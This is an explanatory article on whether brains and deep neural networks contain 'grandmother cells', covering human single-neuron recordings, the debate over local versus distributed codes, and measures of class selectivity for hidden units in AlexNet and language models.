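# Grandmother cells and class-selective units in deep neural networks

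## What is a grandmother cell, and what would count as one in a neural network?

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical brain cell that stands for one person, object or concept, such as your grandmother. Neuroscientists have argued since the late 1960s about whether brains contain such cells. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and language models, consist of many small computing units loosely modelled on brain cells. Some of these units respond strongly to one kind of thing, so researchers now ask whether they are grandmother cells.

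One such element is number 1199 in the layer called fc6 of AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) took the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and recorded how strongly thousands of its elements responded to each. Element 1199 looks like a monarch butterfly cell only in its strongest responses, where 59 of the top 60 photographs showed monarchs. The other 1,182 of the 1,241 monarch photographs produced weaker responses, in a range where photographs of other things also appear, and 72 of them produced no response.

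Whether element 1199 is a grandmother cell for monarchs depends on what the phrase means, and people have used it loosely from the beginning.

### Where the term came from

The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed a serious version of the idea in 1967, before it was named the "grandmother cell". He called his cells "gnostic" neurons, each responding to a face, a hand, an emotional expression or a place. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the proposal to three bodies of work. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that cells in the visual system respond to more specific patterns further from the eye, and Konorski extended the sequence to whole objects. He also knew that damage to one region of cortex impaired visual recognition in monkeys, and that some patients could no longer recognise one sort of thing, such as faces, after a brain injury. If the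 cells for faces are together in one region, damage to that region would explain the loss.

Jerry Lettvin, a neuroscientist at MIT, had not heard of Konorski's neurons when he told his students a joke around 1969. In the joke, a neurosurgeon finds about 18,000 brain cells that respond only to a mother, whether she is seen in person, in a photograph or in caricature. He removes all of them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy wakes up remembering his father and a red dress moving around the house, but not who wore it. He still understands what a mother is but can't remember his own. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

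The term spread so quickly that by 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow could criticise grandmother cells in print without defining them. Textbooks mostly presented them as an extreme view to reject before introducing the idea that the brain represents a grandmother by a pattern of activity across many cells. Some critics were less certain than the textbooks. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) quotes Hubel and Wiesel doubting that such a cell exists and admitting in the same sentence that they had no good alternative. Barwich objects that the term never acquired a fixed meaning, because writers used it both for a cell that responds to *my* grandmother and for a cell that responds to *a* grandmother.

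The term is still ambiguous. Coltheart's *Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed representation* reserves it for a unit that responds to one particular object, such as one's own grandmother or one's own car. Coltheart calls a unit that responds to all elderly ladies, or all cars, a gnostic unit. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who has defended grandmother cells for two decades, uses the term more loosely. His *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* describes a cell that codes for one familiar category, and counts a well-known person as a category. The cell may respond weakly to similar things as long as it responds most strongly to its own category, and the brain identifies the category when the cell's activity passes some threshold. Coltheart replied in the comments that a grandmother is a single thing and so cannot be a category.

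Coltheart's point about English is correct. For networks, the choice between the strict and loose senses mainly affects which units could qualify. A unit for Barack Obama could be a grandmother cell in the strict sense, but a unit for monarch butterflies could be one only in the loose sense, because there are many monarch butterflies.

### Units, filters and neurons

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of units. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a learned weight, adds up the results and outputs a single number, called its activation. A class is one of the categories the network learns to tell apart, such as "monarch butterfly" or "school bus".

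AlexNet's first layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer contains filters, which are small learned pattern detectors that the network applies across the image. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering a patch of 11 by 11 pixels and moving across the photograph four pixels at a time. The resulting grid of responses is the filter's feature map. Researchers usually use "unit" in a convolutional layer to mean one filter and its whole feature map, and they get one activation per photograph by taking, for instance, the largest value in the map. The later layers fc6 and fc7 have 4,096 units each. Every unit in these layers receives input from the entire layer below and has no feature map.

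AlexNet's output layer has one unit for each of its 1,000 classes. One of them stands only for monarch butterflies, because the designers assigned it that class and trained the network to activate it on monarchs. The last layer of a language model likewise has one output for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Finding single-class units in an output layer is therefore uninformative. The interesting cases are hidden units such as element 1199, which lie between input and output, because no designer assigns them a class.

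Most language models are transformers, and their hidden units work a little differently. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, a running state that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer contains a feed-forward block, also called an MLP, with thousands of hidden units known as MLP neurons. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, describe such a neuron as a pair of vectors. One vector detects a pattern in the running state and the other writes something back. In the simplest design, if *x* is the running state and *f* is a fixed function that, for example, turns negative numbers into zero, the neuron computes

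*a* = *f*(*x* · *w*_in)

and then adds *a* × *w*_out to the running state. The number *a* is its activation. So a neuron could detect the end of the name "Barack Obama" and add a vector from which later layers retrieve facts about him. Yona and colleagues call a neuron of this kind an entity cell, by analogy with grandmother cells. Their candidate for Obama is neuron 10,941 in layer 2 of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

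### Local, sparse and distributed codes

The dispute over grandmother cells is fundamentally about codes, or how patterns of activity correspond to things. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, use a definition from 1986. In a local code, each thing has its own computing element. In a distributed code, each thing is a pattern over many elements, and each element helps represent many things. A sparse code activates only a few elements for each thing. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, gives the computer keyboard as an everyday example of a local code, with one key per letter. The paper's example of a dense distributed code is the binary numbers that computers use for the same letters, in which about half the elements are active on average.

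Suppose four units, each either on (1) or off (0), have to represent four items.

| Item | Local code | Sparse code | Dense distributed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 |
| Grandfather | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 1 |
| Cat | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 |
| Bicycle | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 |

In the local code, the first unit is a grandmother cell because it is on only when grandmother is present. In the dense code, each unit is on for exactly two items, so an observer cannot tell which item is present from one active unit and has to read the whole row.

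In the sparse code, the second unit is on for grandmother and for nothing else in the table. If we add an aunt with the pattern 0 1 0 1, the unit is on for her too, so an experimenter who had tested only the first four items could have mistaken it for a grandmother cell.

Földiák and Endres (2008) point out in *Sparse coding* that *N* on-off units can represent at most *N* items in a local code, while a dense code has 2 to the power *N* patterns available. With 100 units, that is 100 items against roughly 10³⁰. A sparse code that turns on exactly three of the 100 units has 161,700 patterns, which is enough for many purposes. Dense patterns can become ambiguous when items appear together. In the dense code above, grandmother and grandfather together turn on all four units, and so do grandmother and the cat. The local code distinguishes the two pairs, but its items share no units, so nothing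 the network learns about grandmother carries over to grandfather. In the sparse code, the two share a unit, so some of that learning can carry over.

Földiák and Endres allow a local code to use a small set of units for each item, provided that no unit represents more than one item.

Plaut and McClelland point out that a code is local or distributed only relative to a chosen set of things. Their example is a 1981 model of reading with one layer of units for letters and another for words. The letter layer is local with respect to letters but distributed with respect to words, because each word activates several letter units and each letter unit is active for many words. Something similar may be true of AlexNet's element 1199. Gale and colleagues suspect that it responds to some unknown visual feature that occurs more often in monarchs than in other classes. If so, it might detect that feature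 well and still be only one part of the network's code for monarchs.

### Four claims behind one phrase

Calling element 1199 a monarch butterfly cell could mean that it responds only to monarchs, that it responds to every monarch, that it is the only unit for monarchs, or that AlexNet relies on it to recognise them. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, and different experiments test each one.

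To show that a unit responds *only* to monarchs, researchers have to test it on things that are not monarchs, ideally all of them. This isn't feasible with a brain. Researchers who record from human patients have time to show perhaps a hundred pictures, and a cell that responded to only one of them might also have responded to a picture they didn't show. Researchers can test a small artificial network more thoroughly. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) describes a task so simple that the experimenters could test every possible input. For larger networks, it proposes testing all the data that one could reasonably expect the network to tell apart, and leaves experimenters and reviewers to decide what is reasonable. Others can then check whether a unit responds only to monarchs, but always relative to a stated set of inputs. They also have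 to agree on what counts as a response. If any activation above zero counts, element 1199 fails, since one of its 60 strongest responses was to something other than a monarch. Bowers would allow weak responses to other things and ask whether some threshold separates them from the responses to monarchs.

Testing whether the unit responds to *every* monarch requires many photographs of monarchs, including badly lit and half-hidden ones, and a count of the misses. Element 1199 does badly on this test, since its activation was zero for 72 photographs of monarchs. For a person's name, the corresponding test uses nicknames, misspellings and other languages. Yona and colleagues repeated their search with altered spellings and phrasings of "Barack Obama", and most of them led to the same neuron.

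Responding to every member of a class and responding only to members are separate conditions. A unit that was equally active for all photographs would meet the first condition for monarch butterflies, and a unit that responded to just one photograph of a monarch would meet the second, but neither would be much use for finding butterflies. A localist unit meets both conditions, in the sense that every member of the class activates it more than any non-member does. Gale and colleagues use this definition, which is close to what Bowers means by a grandmother cell.

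Hardly anyone has seriously defended the third claim, that there is *one and only one* unit for each thing, and it appears mainly in refutations. Lettvin's surgeon had 18,000 mother cells to remove, and Gross notes that with so much redundancy the loss of a cell or two need not matter. One can test the claim in a network by searching all the other units for one that prefers the same thing. AlexNet fails this test, because Gale and colleagues also report a monarch-preferring unit in layer fc7. A unit in a later layer may just pass on what earlier ones have computed, so a fair search also compares units within the same layer.

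None of this shows that the network relies on the unit. Thomas and French (2016) illustrate this in *Grandmother cells* with an imaginary food machine. A neural network uses a customer's weight, blood sugar and other data to choose whether to serve pie, salad, noodles or steak. An extra output, trained in the same way as the others, only switches on a lamp whose colour matches the meal, such as red for pie or green for salad. Unplugging the lamp would not change what the machine serves.

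Thomas and French describe three ways in which grandmother cells might be wired into a brain. Dead-end cells have nothing downstream of them. Bottleneck cells carry nearly all the traffic between the distributed representation of grandmother and the behaviour of greeting her, so a person who lost them would fail to recognise her but would still recognise everyone else. Integrated cells feed into behaviour alongside the distributed population, which can produce the behaviour without them. Thomas and French think this arrangement is the most likely in real brains. A recording of the cells' activity could look the same in all three cases.

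Telling them apart requires an intervention. The usual method is ablation, which fixes the unit's activation, normally at zero, to see what the network can no longer do. The test needs a control, because a drop in performance on everything would be little evidence of a specific effect on monarchs. Lettvin's surgeon used such a control by asking Portnoy about his father. In the 1981 reading model, the outcome is clear in advance because the designers made the one unit for "time" a bottleneck. As Plaut and McClelland observe, without that unit the model can no longer recognize "time" as a word.

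Yona and colleagues multiplied the activation of their Obama neuron by −3. The model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump, the control, stayed at 0.996. This is good evidence that the neuron specifically affects what the model retrieves about Obama. But reversing the neuron's sign makes it add the opposite of its usual vector to the running state, which may do more harm than removing it would. An ablation that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, because if a layer contains several monarch units, removing one may have no effect even though removing them all would harm AlexNet's performance.

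## What have recordings from brains shown?

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. The patients then spend a week or more in hospital, and some agree to look at pictures for researchers. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, worked with eight such patients, whose seizures drugs could not control. The electrodes ended in fine wires in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is important for memory. Doctors chose the positions on medical grounds alone, so the researchers recorded whatever cells were near the wires.

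### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. The team identified which pictures had produced a response, then showed the patient three to eight different views of each person or thing in those pictures. These later sessions used about 89 pictures and lasted around half an hour. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient pressed a key to indicate whether it contained a face.

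Over 21 of these sessions, the wires picked up 993 distinct signals, 343 from single neurons and 650 from small groups of neurons that the team could not separate. Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. The team counted a signal as responding to a picture if it contained at least two spikes between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared, and if its activity was more than five standard deviations above its average before the picture appeared. By this rule, 132 signals responded to at least one picture, and on average each responded to only 2.8% of the pictures.

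The most famous recording came from a single neuron in one patient's left hippocampus. The patient saw 87 pictures, including seven of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own. The neuron responded to all seven, firing about five spikes per picture. It was nearly silent otherwise, including when the patient saw other famous faces, unknown faces, buildings, animals, and pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt. The next day the neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the series *Friends*.

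A threshold on the neuron's response separated the seven pictures of Aniston alone from all the others, so on this set the neuron meets the definition of a localist unit. But the researchers had counted the pictures of Aniston with Pitt as pictures of something else. If those count as pictures of Aniston, the neuron's responses to some members of its class fell below the threshold.

A neuron in another patient responded to the actress Halle Berry in photographs, in a drawing and in costume as Catwoman, but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. It also responded to her written name, which shares no visual features with her face. A group of cells responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient mistook for the Opera House.

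Quian Quiroga and colleagues found that 51 of the 132 responding signals responded reliably across different views of a person, building, animal or object, and eight of those 51 did so for two different things. Only eight of the 132 responded to both a person or thing and its written name. Later writers called such neurons concept cells.

### How many things does one cell respond to?

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not think they had found grandmother cells, because some of the neurons responded to more than one person and the patients had seen only a tiny part of what they could recognise. They also doubted that a search for grandmother cells would have succeeded so easily. *Sparse but not 'grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues, 2008) argued against grandmother cells using an estimate from *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial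 Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006), which was based on 34 recording sessions with 11 patients.

A neuron responds to some fraction, *a*, of the things a person can recognise. If the person can recognise *U* things, *a* is 1/*U* for a grandmother cell and about one half for a neuron in a fully distributed code. If a neuron responds to only one of 100 pictures shown, the most likely value of *a* is 1%, even though the neuron looks like a grandmother cell. At that value, if the person can recognise 20,000 things, the neuron would respond to 200 of them, and 199 of those might not have been in the experiment.

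The small sample of cells leads to the same conclusion. An average session in this data set had 42 signals and 88 pictures. Suppose that patients recognise 10,000 things and every neuron responds to exactly one. If the pictures were a random draw from those things, the researchers should have found about one responding neuron every three sessions. They found nearly eight per session. The team preferred pictures of things the patients knew well, but that alone is unlikely to explain a roughly twentyfold difference.

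To estimate *a*, Waydo and colleagues calculated how probable the observed responses would be for each possible value. For a single neuron shown *S* pictures, the probability of *k* responses is

P(*k*) = C(*S*, *k*) × *a*^*k* × (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *k*)

where C(*S*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pictures from *S*. They extended this to many neurons recorded at once, treated all values of *a* as equally likely beforehand, and used Bayes' rule to find which values the data favoured. The average came out at 0.54%, with the most probable value at 0.23%. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, 0.54% means that each neuron responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them. With about a billion neurons in the medial temporal lobe, it also means that a typical picture activates about five million.

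Plaut and McClelland report the 2008 paper's figures as 50 to 150 objects per neuron and two million neurons per object. These two estimates come from different values of *a*. Two million corresponds to the most probable value, 0.23%, at which a neuron would respond to only about 23 to 69 objects. Even the lowest of these estimates is well above one object per neuron.

The calculation assumes that a neuron either responds or doesn't, that neurons respond independently, and that all of them have the same *a*. Lowering the cutoff from five standard deviations to three raises the average to 1.2%. Waydo and colleagues regarded their figure as an upper limit, because familiar pictures probably evoke more responses than unfamiliar ones and because electrodes miss silent cells. A wire may have more than a hundred neurons within range but pick up only one to five. The researchers also allowed that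 the neurons might signal how recent or familiar a thing is. In that case, a neuron might respond to one or a few of the hundreds of things the memory system is currently tracking, which would make it much closer to a grandmother cell.

The weakest assumption is the single shared *a*, which predicts about 16 responding neurons in an average session, twice as many as the experiments found. Collins and Jin (2006), in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, argued that experiments are strongly biased against detecting grandmother cells, and that failing to find them is compatible with their existence. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, tested the shared value on a later data set and found that it fitted very badly. A model with two groups of neurons fitted the hippocampus data well, with 7% of the neurons responding to 2.6% of pictures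 and the other 93% responding to only 0.1%. The model fitted the other areas less well.

On those figures, a neuron from the quiet majority has about a one in ten chance of responding to at least one of 100 pictures. Around two fifths of the neurons that an experimenter sees responding would come from the busy 7%, so published examples misrepresent the typical cell. Out of the same 10,000 to 30,000 objects, a quiet neuron would respond to perhaps 10 to 30. This is still a sparse code rather than a local one, but it's much closer to local than the 2008 estimate.

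### The exchange in *Psychological Review*

Bowers thought psychologists had dismissed grandmother cells too quickly. In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), he argued that highly selective neurons are compatible with localist theories, in which a dedicated unit stands for each familiar word, face or object. He distinguished what a neuron responds to from what it codes for. In the 1981 reading model, the word "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue", but the unit still stands for "blue". A neuron that responds to several faces might likewise code for only one of them.

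Plaut and McClelland replied that Bowers had never defined "codes for". They took him to mean that the knowledge needed to recognise a thing is stored in the connections of one unit. A recording of activity can't show whether a brain stores knowledge this way, because storing it differently can produce the same activity. They also questioned the examples, such as a 1992 study of monkeys in which one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to just one of 27 faces. Without testing systematic variations of that face, nobody can tell whether the neuron responded to the whole face or to some part of it that the other 26 lacked.

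Bowers had also suggested that the 50 to 150 items might all be the same person, but Plaut and McClelland showed that this is a mistake, because the estimate concerns distinct things. If the neuron responded to only one person, *a* would be 1/*U*. Since *a* is at least 0.2%, the patient could then recognise at most 500 things in total.

Their deeper objection was about what counts as one thing. A grandmother is a clear case, but most objects people recognise are ones they have never seen before, such as a particular tulip in a vase or this morning's piece of toast. A localist can propose a unit for toast in general, but there are many kinds of toast, and wherever the localist stops adding units, the code will lose some distinction that matters in some situation. If every past piece of toast has its own unit and all of them help to recognise the next one, the code is no longer local.

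Bowers answered that the theory concerns only familiar things that a person can identify. McClelland needs a unit for one particular tulip only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip unit identifies it as a tulip, and cells active at lower levels of the visual system could account for how that particular tulip looks. The same reasoning answers the toast example. Bowers also concedes, in effect, that the brain represents the details of a particular tulip with a pattern over many cells, so the remaining dispute is whether there is also a dedicated tulip cell at the top level. The signal that responded to both the Opera House and the temple fits Bowers's idea that a cell's category depends on what the person can tell apart, but a sparse distributed code could produce the same result.

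Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, doubted that anyone could apply these categories to real data. They saw local, sparse and distributed codes as regions of one continuum and proposed measuring sparseness instead. They expected sparseness to vary between brain areas, with distributed codes in the early sensory areas and sparser ones higher up. However, Magyar and Collins note that another common definition of sparseness, which takes weak responses into account, has given values of 30% to 40%. They argue that this definition can mislead when a neuron has many small, variable responses and a few very large ones.

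All of this concerns the medial temporal lobe, which people may not need for recognising anything. Quian Quiroga and colleagues point out that patients who have lost parts of it on both sides can generally still perceive pictures normally, and they link the neurons they recorded to memory. Plaut and McClelland therefore say that the hippocampal recordings don't bear directly on Bowers's hypothesis, which is about how people recognise what they see.

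### Unfamiliar faces and patients with brain damage

In 2017 Chang and Tsao recorded from the visual cortex of monkeys looking at unfamiliar human faces. Each neuron responded to one dimension of a 50-dimensional "face space", and the pattern of activity across about 200 neurons was enough to identify a face. They concluded that single cells do not encode individual faces. Bowers objected that no version of grandmother cell theory predicts a cell for a stranger. Bowers, Martin and Gale make the same objection more generally in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, arguing that the issue is how the brain identifies familiar things.

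Bowers is right that the monkey experiment could not have found the cells he has in mind. But the experiment does show that visual cortex can distinguish faces without them, so it is less clear why the brain would need them. Bowers finds a possible reason in artificial networks, which sometimes develop highly selective units during training.

Thomas and French raise a different objection, based on agnosia, the loss of the ability to recognise things after brain damage. If a small group of cells were responsible for recognising one's grandmother, some patient should have become unable to recognise her while still recognising everyone else. They found no report of such a case. A review of 79 patients with selective losses described people who could no longer recognise living things, or more narrowly animals or fruit and vegetables. People with prosopagnosia have trouble recognising faces in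 general.

This is good evidence against a compact cluster of cells for each person. It's weaker evidence against cells that are scattered and mixed with others, because a stroke or an infection damages whatever tissue it reaches. Either one is unlikely to remove only the cells for one person, the way Lettvin's surgeon did.

Thomas and French have more direct evidence from an experiment on monkeys that had learned to tell pictures of trees from other pictures. Researchers recorded 219 neurons in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, and trained a simple artificial network to detect from the recordings whether the monkey had seen a tree. The network was right 83% of the time. Leaving out 57 neurons that responded only to trees or only to non-trees made no significant difference, but leaving out 49 that responded to both and preferred one made the network much less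 accurate.

This is probably because no selective neuron responded to all trees, and together the selective neurons responded to too few of them. The researchers removed those cells only from the analysis, so the result doesn't show what the monkey would have done without them. The monkey's brain may also use its neurons' responses differently from the network.

### Neurons for faces that look alike

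Aniston and Kudrow appeared in the same series and both are blonde women, so the neuron's response to both could reflect what the patient knew about them or what they look like.

In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, Rey, Gori and colleagues argue that neurons in the medial temporal lobe tend not to represent sensory features, and that this helps with memory. In their account, the neocortex supplies the visual details. The Halle Berry neuron's response to her written name supports this view.

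Another group has found neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus that respond to several unrelated people with similar faces. The group measured similarity with an artificial network. Each layer of such a network produces a list of activations for a photograph, and researchers can use these lists to place photographs on a map where similar faces are close together. They then mark the photographs that excite a recorded neuron. If those photographs show several people and fall within one region of the map, the neuron probably responds to features that the faces share.

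*Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) describes that earlier result and extends it with VGG-16, a network trained to recognise faces. The group gave the network 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. Some units responded most strongly to photographs of one person and others to photographs of several people. The network's units also showed the same region-based pattern that the group had seen in human neurons.

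Training moves different people apart on the network's map and brings different photographs of the same person together, so the map is not a neutral measure of appearance. Experimenters can still use it to predict which strangers will excite a neuron, and a neuron that responds to strangers because of their features is not a grandmother cell in either the strict or the loose sense. The two views may describe different neurons, or the same neurons tested with different pictures.

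*A neural computational framework for face processing* suggests how both could be true. The study recorded from people's visual cortex and medial temporal lobe. The visual cortex represented faces by their position along a set of feature axes, as in the monkey experiment. Neurons in the medial temporal lobe responded to faces within a limited region of the space that those axes define. If that region were small enough, it might contain only one familiar person, and the neuron would look like a concept cell unless researchers also tested it with similar faces.

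### More recent recordings

Newer work has mostly studied populations of cells. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 signals in 25 patients who saw ten pictures from each of ten categories. A classifier could identify a picture's category from the pattern of activity across the population, even for pictures it had not been trained on. Researchers would miss this information if they only identified which neurons respond to one thing.

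*Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* analyses 721 neurons from people remembering pictures in five categories. The code for these categories was distributed across the neurons, although each neuron contributed only during short periods. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* examines memory for individual items and finds signs of a sparse code, in which a few neurons respond strongly and the rest respond little. Those signs appeared only in the hippocampus, and only for items that people later remembered and that had raised a neuron's firing when first shown. The two findings are compatible, because a code can be distributed for broad categories and sparse for single items.

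A neuron's preference may also depend on the task. Donoghue, Cao and Han (2023) recorded the same human neurons during a memory task and a spatial task, and some neurons encoded different things in the two tasks. A label such as "Jennifer Aniston neuron" may therefore apply only during the task used to test the neuron.

Time with the subject limits all of these experiments. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) partly avoided this limit by using "digital twins", artificial networks trained to predict each neuron's response to an image. They had twins for 438 neurons from V1, the first visual area of the monkey cortex, and 205 from V4, an intermediate one. They ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins and, for each neuron, took the 15 predicted to excite it most and the 15 predicted to excite it least. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, captioned the photographs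 and condensed the captions into a short description of what the neuron responds to most strongly. An image generator then made new pictures from the description.

The twins predicted that the new pictures would drive 96.1% of the V4 neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural photographs. Random photographs did this for about 10% of neurons. Pictures made to suppress the neurons worked about as well in V4, but in V1 they worked for only 56% of neurons.

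Most of these neurons have preferences that a person can put into words, for edges in V1 and for combinations of shape, colour and texture in V4. Neither kind of preference requires a neuron dedicated to one object. The test used the twins' predictions rather than new recordings from the monkeys, so a description could pass and still be wrong if the twin is wrong about its neuron.

### From brains to artificial networks

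Researchers can record an artificial network more completely than a brain. Gale and colleagues could record AlexNet's units directly on hundreds of thousands of photographs, while the patients in Los Angeles saw about 90 pictures per session and electrodes recorded a few dozen of a billion neurons. Silent units are as easy to record as active ones. Researchers can count the units that prefer monarch butterflies, whereas Waydo and colleagues had to estimate such numbers for neurons. Unlike accidental brain damage, working with a network also lets researchers switch off exactly those units and run the same photographs again.

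The figure of 50 to 150 things per neuron does not apply to artificial networks such as AlexNet, because it describes one region of the human brain and depends on a threshold set relative to a neuron's resting activity. AlexNet has no resting activity between photographs. It also has no memory of having met anyone, so its units are a poor match for hippocampal neurons. The entity cells that Yona and colleagues found in language models may be a closer match, since they help to retrieve facts about a person.

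Some of the difficulties with brain recordings also apply to deep neural networks. An experimenter has to decide what counts as one thing, and a unit that seems to represent a particular person may respond to features that other people share.

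## How is the selectivity of a unit measured?

Researchers can record a unit's response to every image in a dataset and then reduce those activations, as many as a million, to one score. They have proposed many measures, and the same unit can score near the maximum on one and near zero on another. The reasons are easiest to see with an invented unit, because we can choose its responses.

### One unit at two thresholds

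Suppose a network sorts images into 1,000 classes, and the test set has 1,000 images of each. One hidden unit has a mean activation of 40 for images of class A and 2 for the rest. Of the 60 images that activate it most strongly, 57 show A. An activation threshold low enough to include 900 of the 1,000 images of A also includes 5% of the other 999,000 images.

| Threshold | Images of A above it | Other images above it | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
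|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 57 | 3 | 5.7% | 95% | 0.0003% |
| Low | 900 | 49,950 | 90% | 1.8% | 5% |

Recall is the share of images of class A that pass the threshold. Precision is the share of images passing the threshold that belong to class A. The false positive rate is the share of images from other classes that pass the threshold, and specificity is one minus that rate.

### Comparing averages

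Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience, which later papers call CCMAS. They find the class with the highest mean activation and compare that mean with the mean for all other classes:

selectivity index = (mean for the preferred class − mean for the others) / (mean for the preferred class + mean for the others)

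The index is 0 if the means are equal and 1 if only one class activates the unit. For the invented unit it is 38/42, or about 0.90.

The index increases with the ratio between two averages and doesn't measure how the activations spread around them. The mean of 40 could come from 400 images with an activation of 100 and 600 with an activation of 0. A unit that responded to a single image of A and to nothing else would get the maximum score of 1.

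The formula is also meant for activations that are never negative, which was true of the hidden units that Morcos and colleagues studied. Units in many language models can have negative activations. If the two means are 3 and −1, for example, the index is 2, which is above its intended maximum of 1.

### Looking at the strongest responses

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, showed paid online workers the 60 images that most excited a unit, cut down to the regions that drove the response. The workers named the common theme in their own words and marked the images that didn't fit. The unit's precision is the share that did fit. As a check on the workers, each set included three images that they had to reject. The analysis of what units detect included only units with a precision above 75%.

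Gale and colleagues replaced the workers with the dataset's own labels and defined precision as the largest share of the 60 images that came from a single class. The invented unit has a precision of 0.95 by this measure and easily qualifies as a detector for A. The other 943 images of A don't affect the score, so it would be the same if the unit did not respond to any of them. Using 60 images also limits the score for smaller classes. If a class had only 50 images, even a perfect unit could not score above 0.83.

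Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, count classes instead. They take the *N* images that excite a unit most, usually 100, and weight each by its activation. *M* is the smallest number of classes that together make up a chosen share of the total weight. Then

class selectivity index = (*N* − *M*) / (*N* − 1)

which is 1 if one class is enough and 0 if every image comes from a different class. Rafegas and colleagues set the share at 100%, so *M* counts every class that appears at all.

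If the invented unit's top 100 images include 87 of A and 13 others, each from a different class, *M* is 14 and the index is 0.87. If the 13 others all came from class B, the index would be 0.99, with the same number of wrong images. The index therefore depends more on how many classes appear in the top 100 than on how many images are wrong. It is also quite lenient, since a unit can score 0.6 with about 40 classes among its 100 images. Like precision in the top 60, it does not account for members of the class that the unit misses.

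### Separating one class from the rest

The localist criterion takes the whole test set into account, because it requires every image of A to excite the unit more than any image of something else. The invented unit fails because three of the 60 images that excite it most are not of A.

This test is all-or-nothing, so a unit that misses one image fails along with a unit that responds at random. Gale and colleagues therefore also measure recall at perfect precision, which is the proportion of images of A that activate the unit more than any image from another class does. A localist unit scores 100%. If the highest-ranked image from another class is 21st for the invented unit, that unit scores 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.

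Recall at perfect precision would drop to zero if the one image that activates the unit most strongly were mislabelled. A looser version of the score requires only 95% precision, and the hypothetical unit's recall is then at least 5.7%.

Informedness gives equal weight to catching A and to rejecting everything else:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

A unit whose activation is unrelated to the class scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The invented unit scores 0.057 at the high threshold and 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85 at the low one. Gale and colleagues try every class and every threshold and report the highest value, called the maximum informedness.

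The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. The AUC equals the probability that a random image of A excites the unit more than a random image of something else, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5. The two thresholds in the table give only two points on the invented unit's curve, which place its AUC between 0.86 and 0.995. Joining the points with straight lines gives about 0.93.

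### Why rare classes lower precision

At the low threshold, the invented unit has an informedness of 0.85, but only 1.8% of the images above the threshold show A. There is no contradiction, because only one image in 1,000 shows A. If *p* is the share of images that show A, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

With *R* at 90% and *F* at 5%, the precision depends entirely on how many equally large classes the test set contains:

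| Classes in the test set | Other images above the threshold | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 94.7% |
| 10 | 450 | 66.7% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 1,000 | 49,950 | 1.8% |

Recall, informedness and (other things being equal) AUC are the same in every row.

To reach a precision of 50% with 1,000 classes, the unit can have at most 900 false positives among the 999,000 images from other classes. Its false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%, but its informedness would rise only from 0.85 to 0.90. For a precision of 95% at the same recall, it could have only 47 false positives.

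Gale and colleagues found the same pattern in AlexNet. They report a "false alarm rate" above 99% there, but this figure is one minus precision, not the false positive rate.

Both numbers are correct. A is still very unlikely when this unit passes its low threshold, but the response multiplies the odds of A by 18 (0.90 divided by 0.05), and a later layer can combine it with the responses of other units. Low precision means the unit cannot detect A reliably on its own, but it may still be a useful part of a distributed code.

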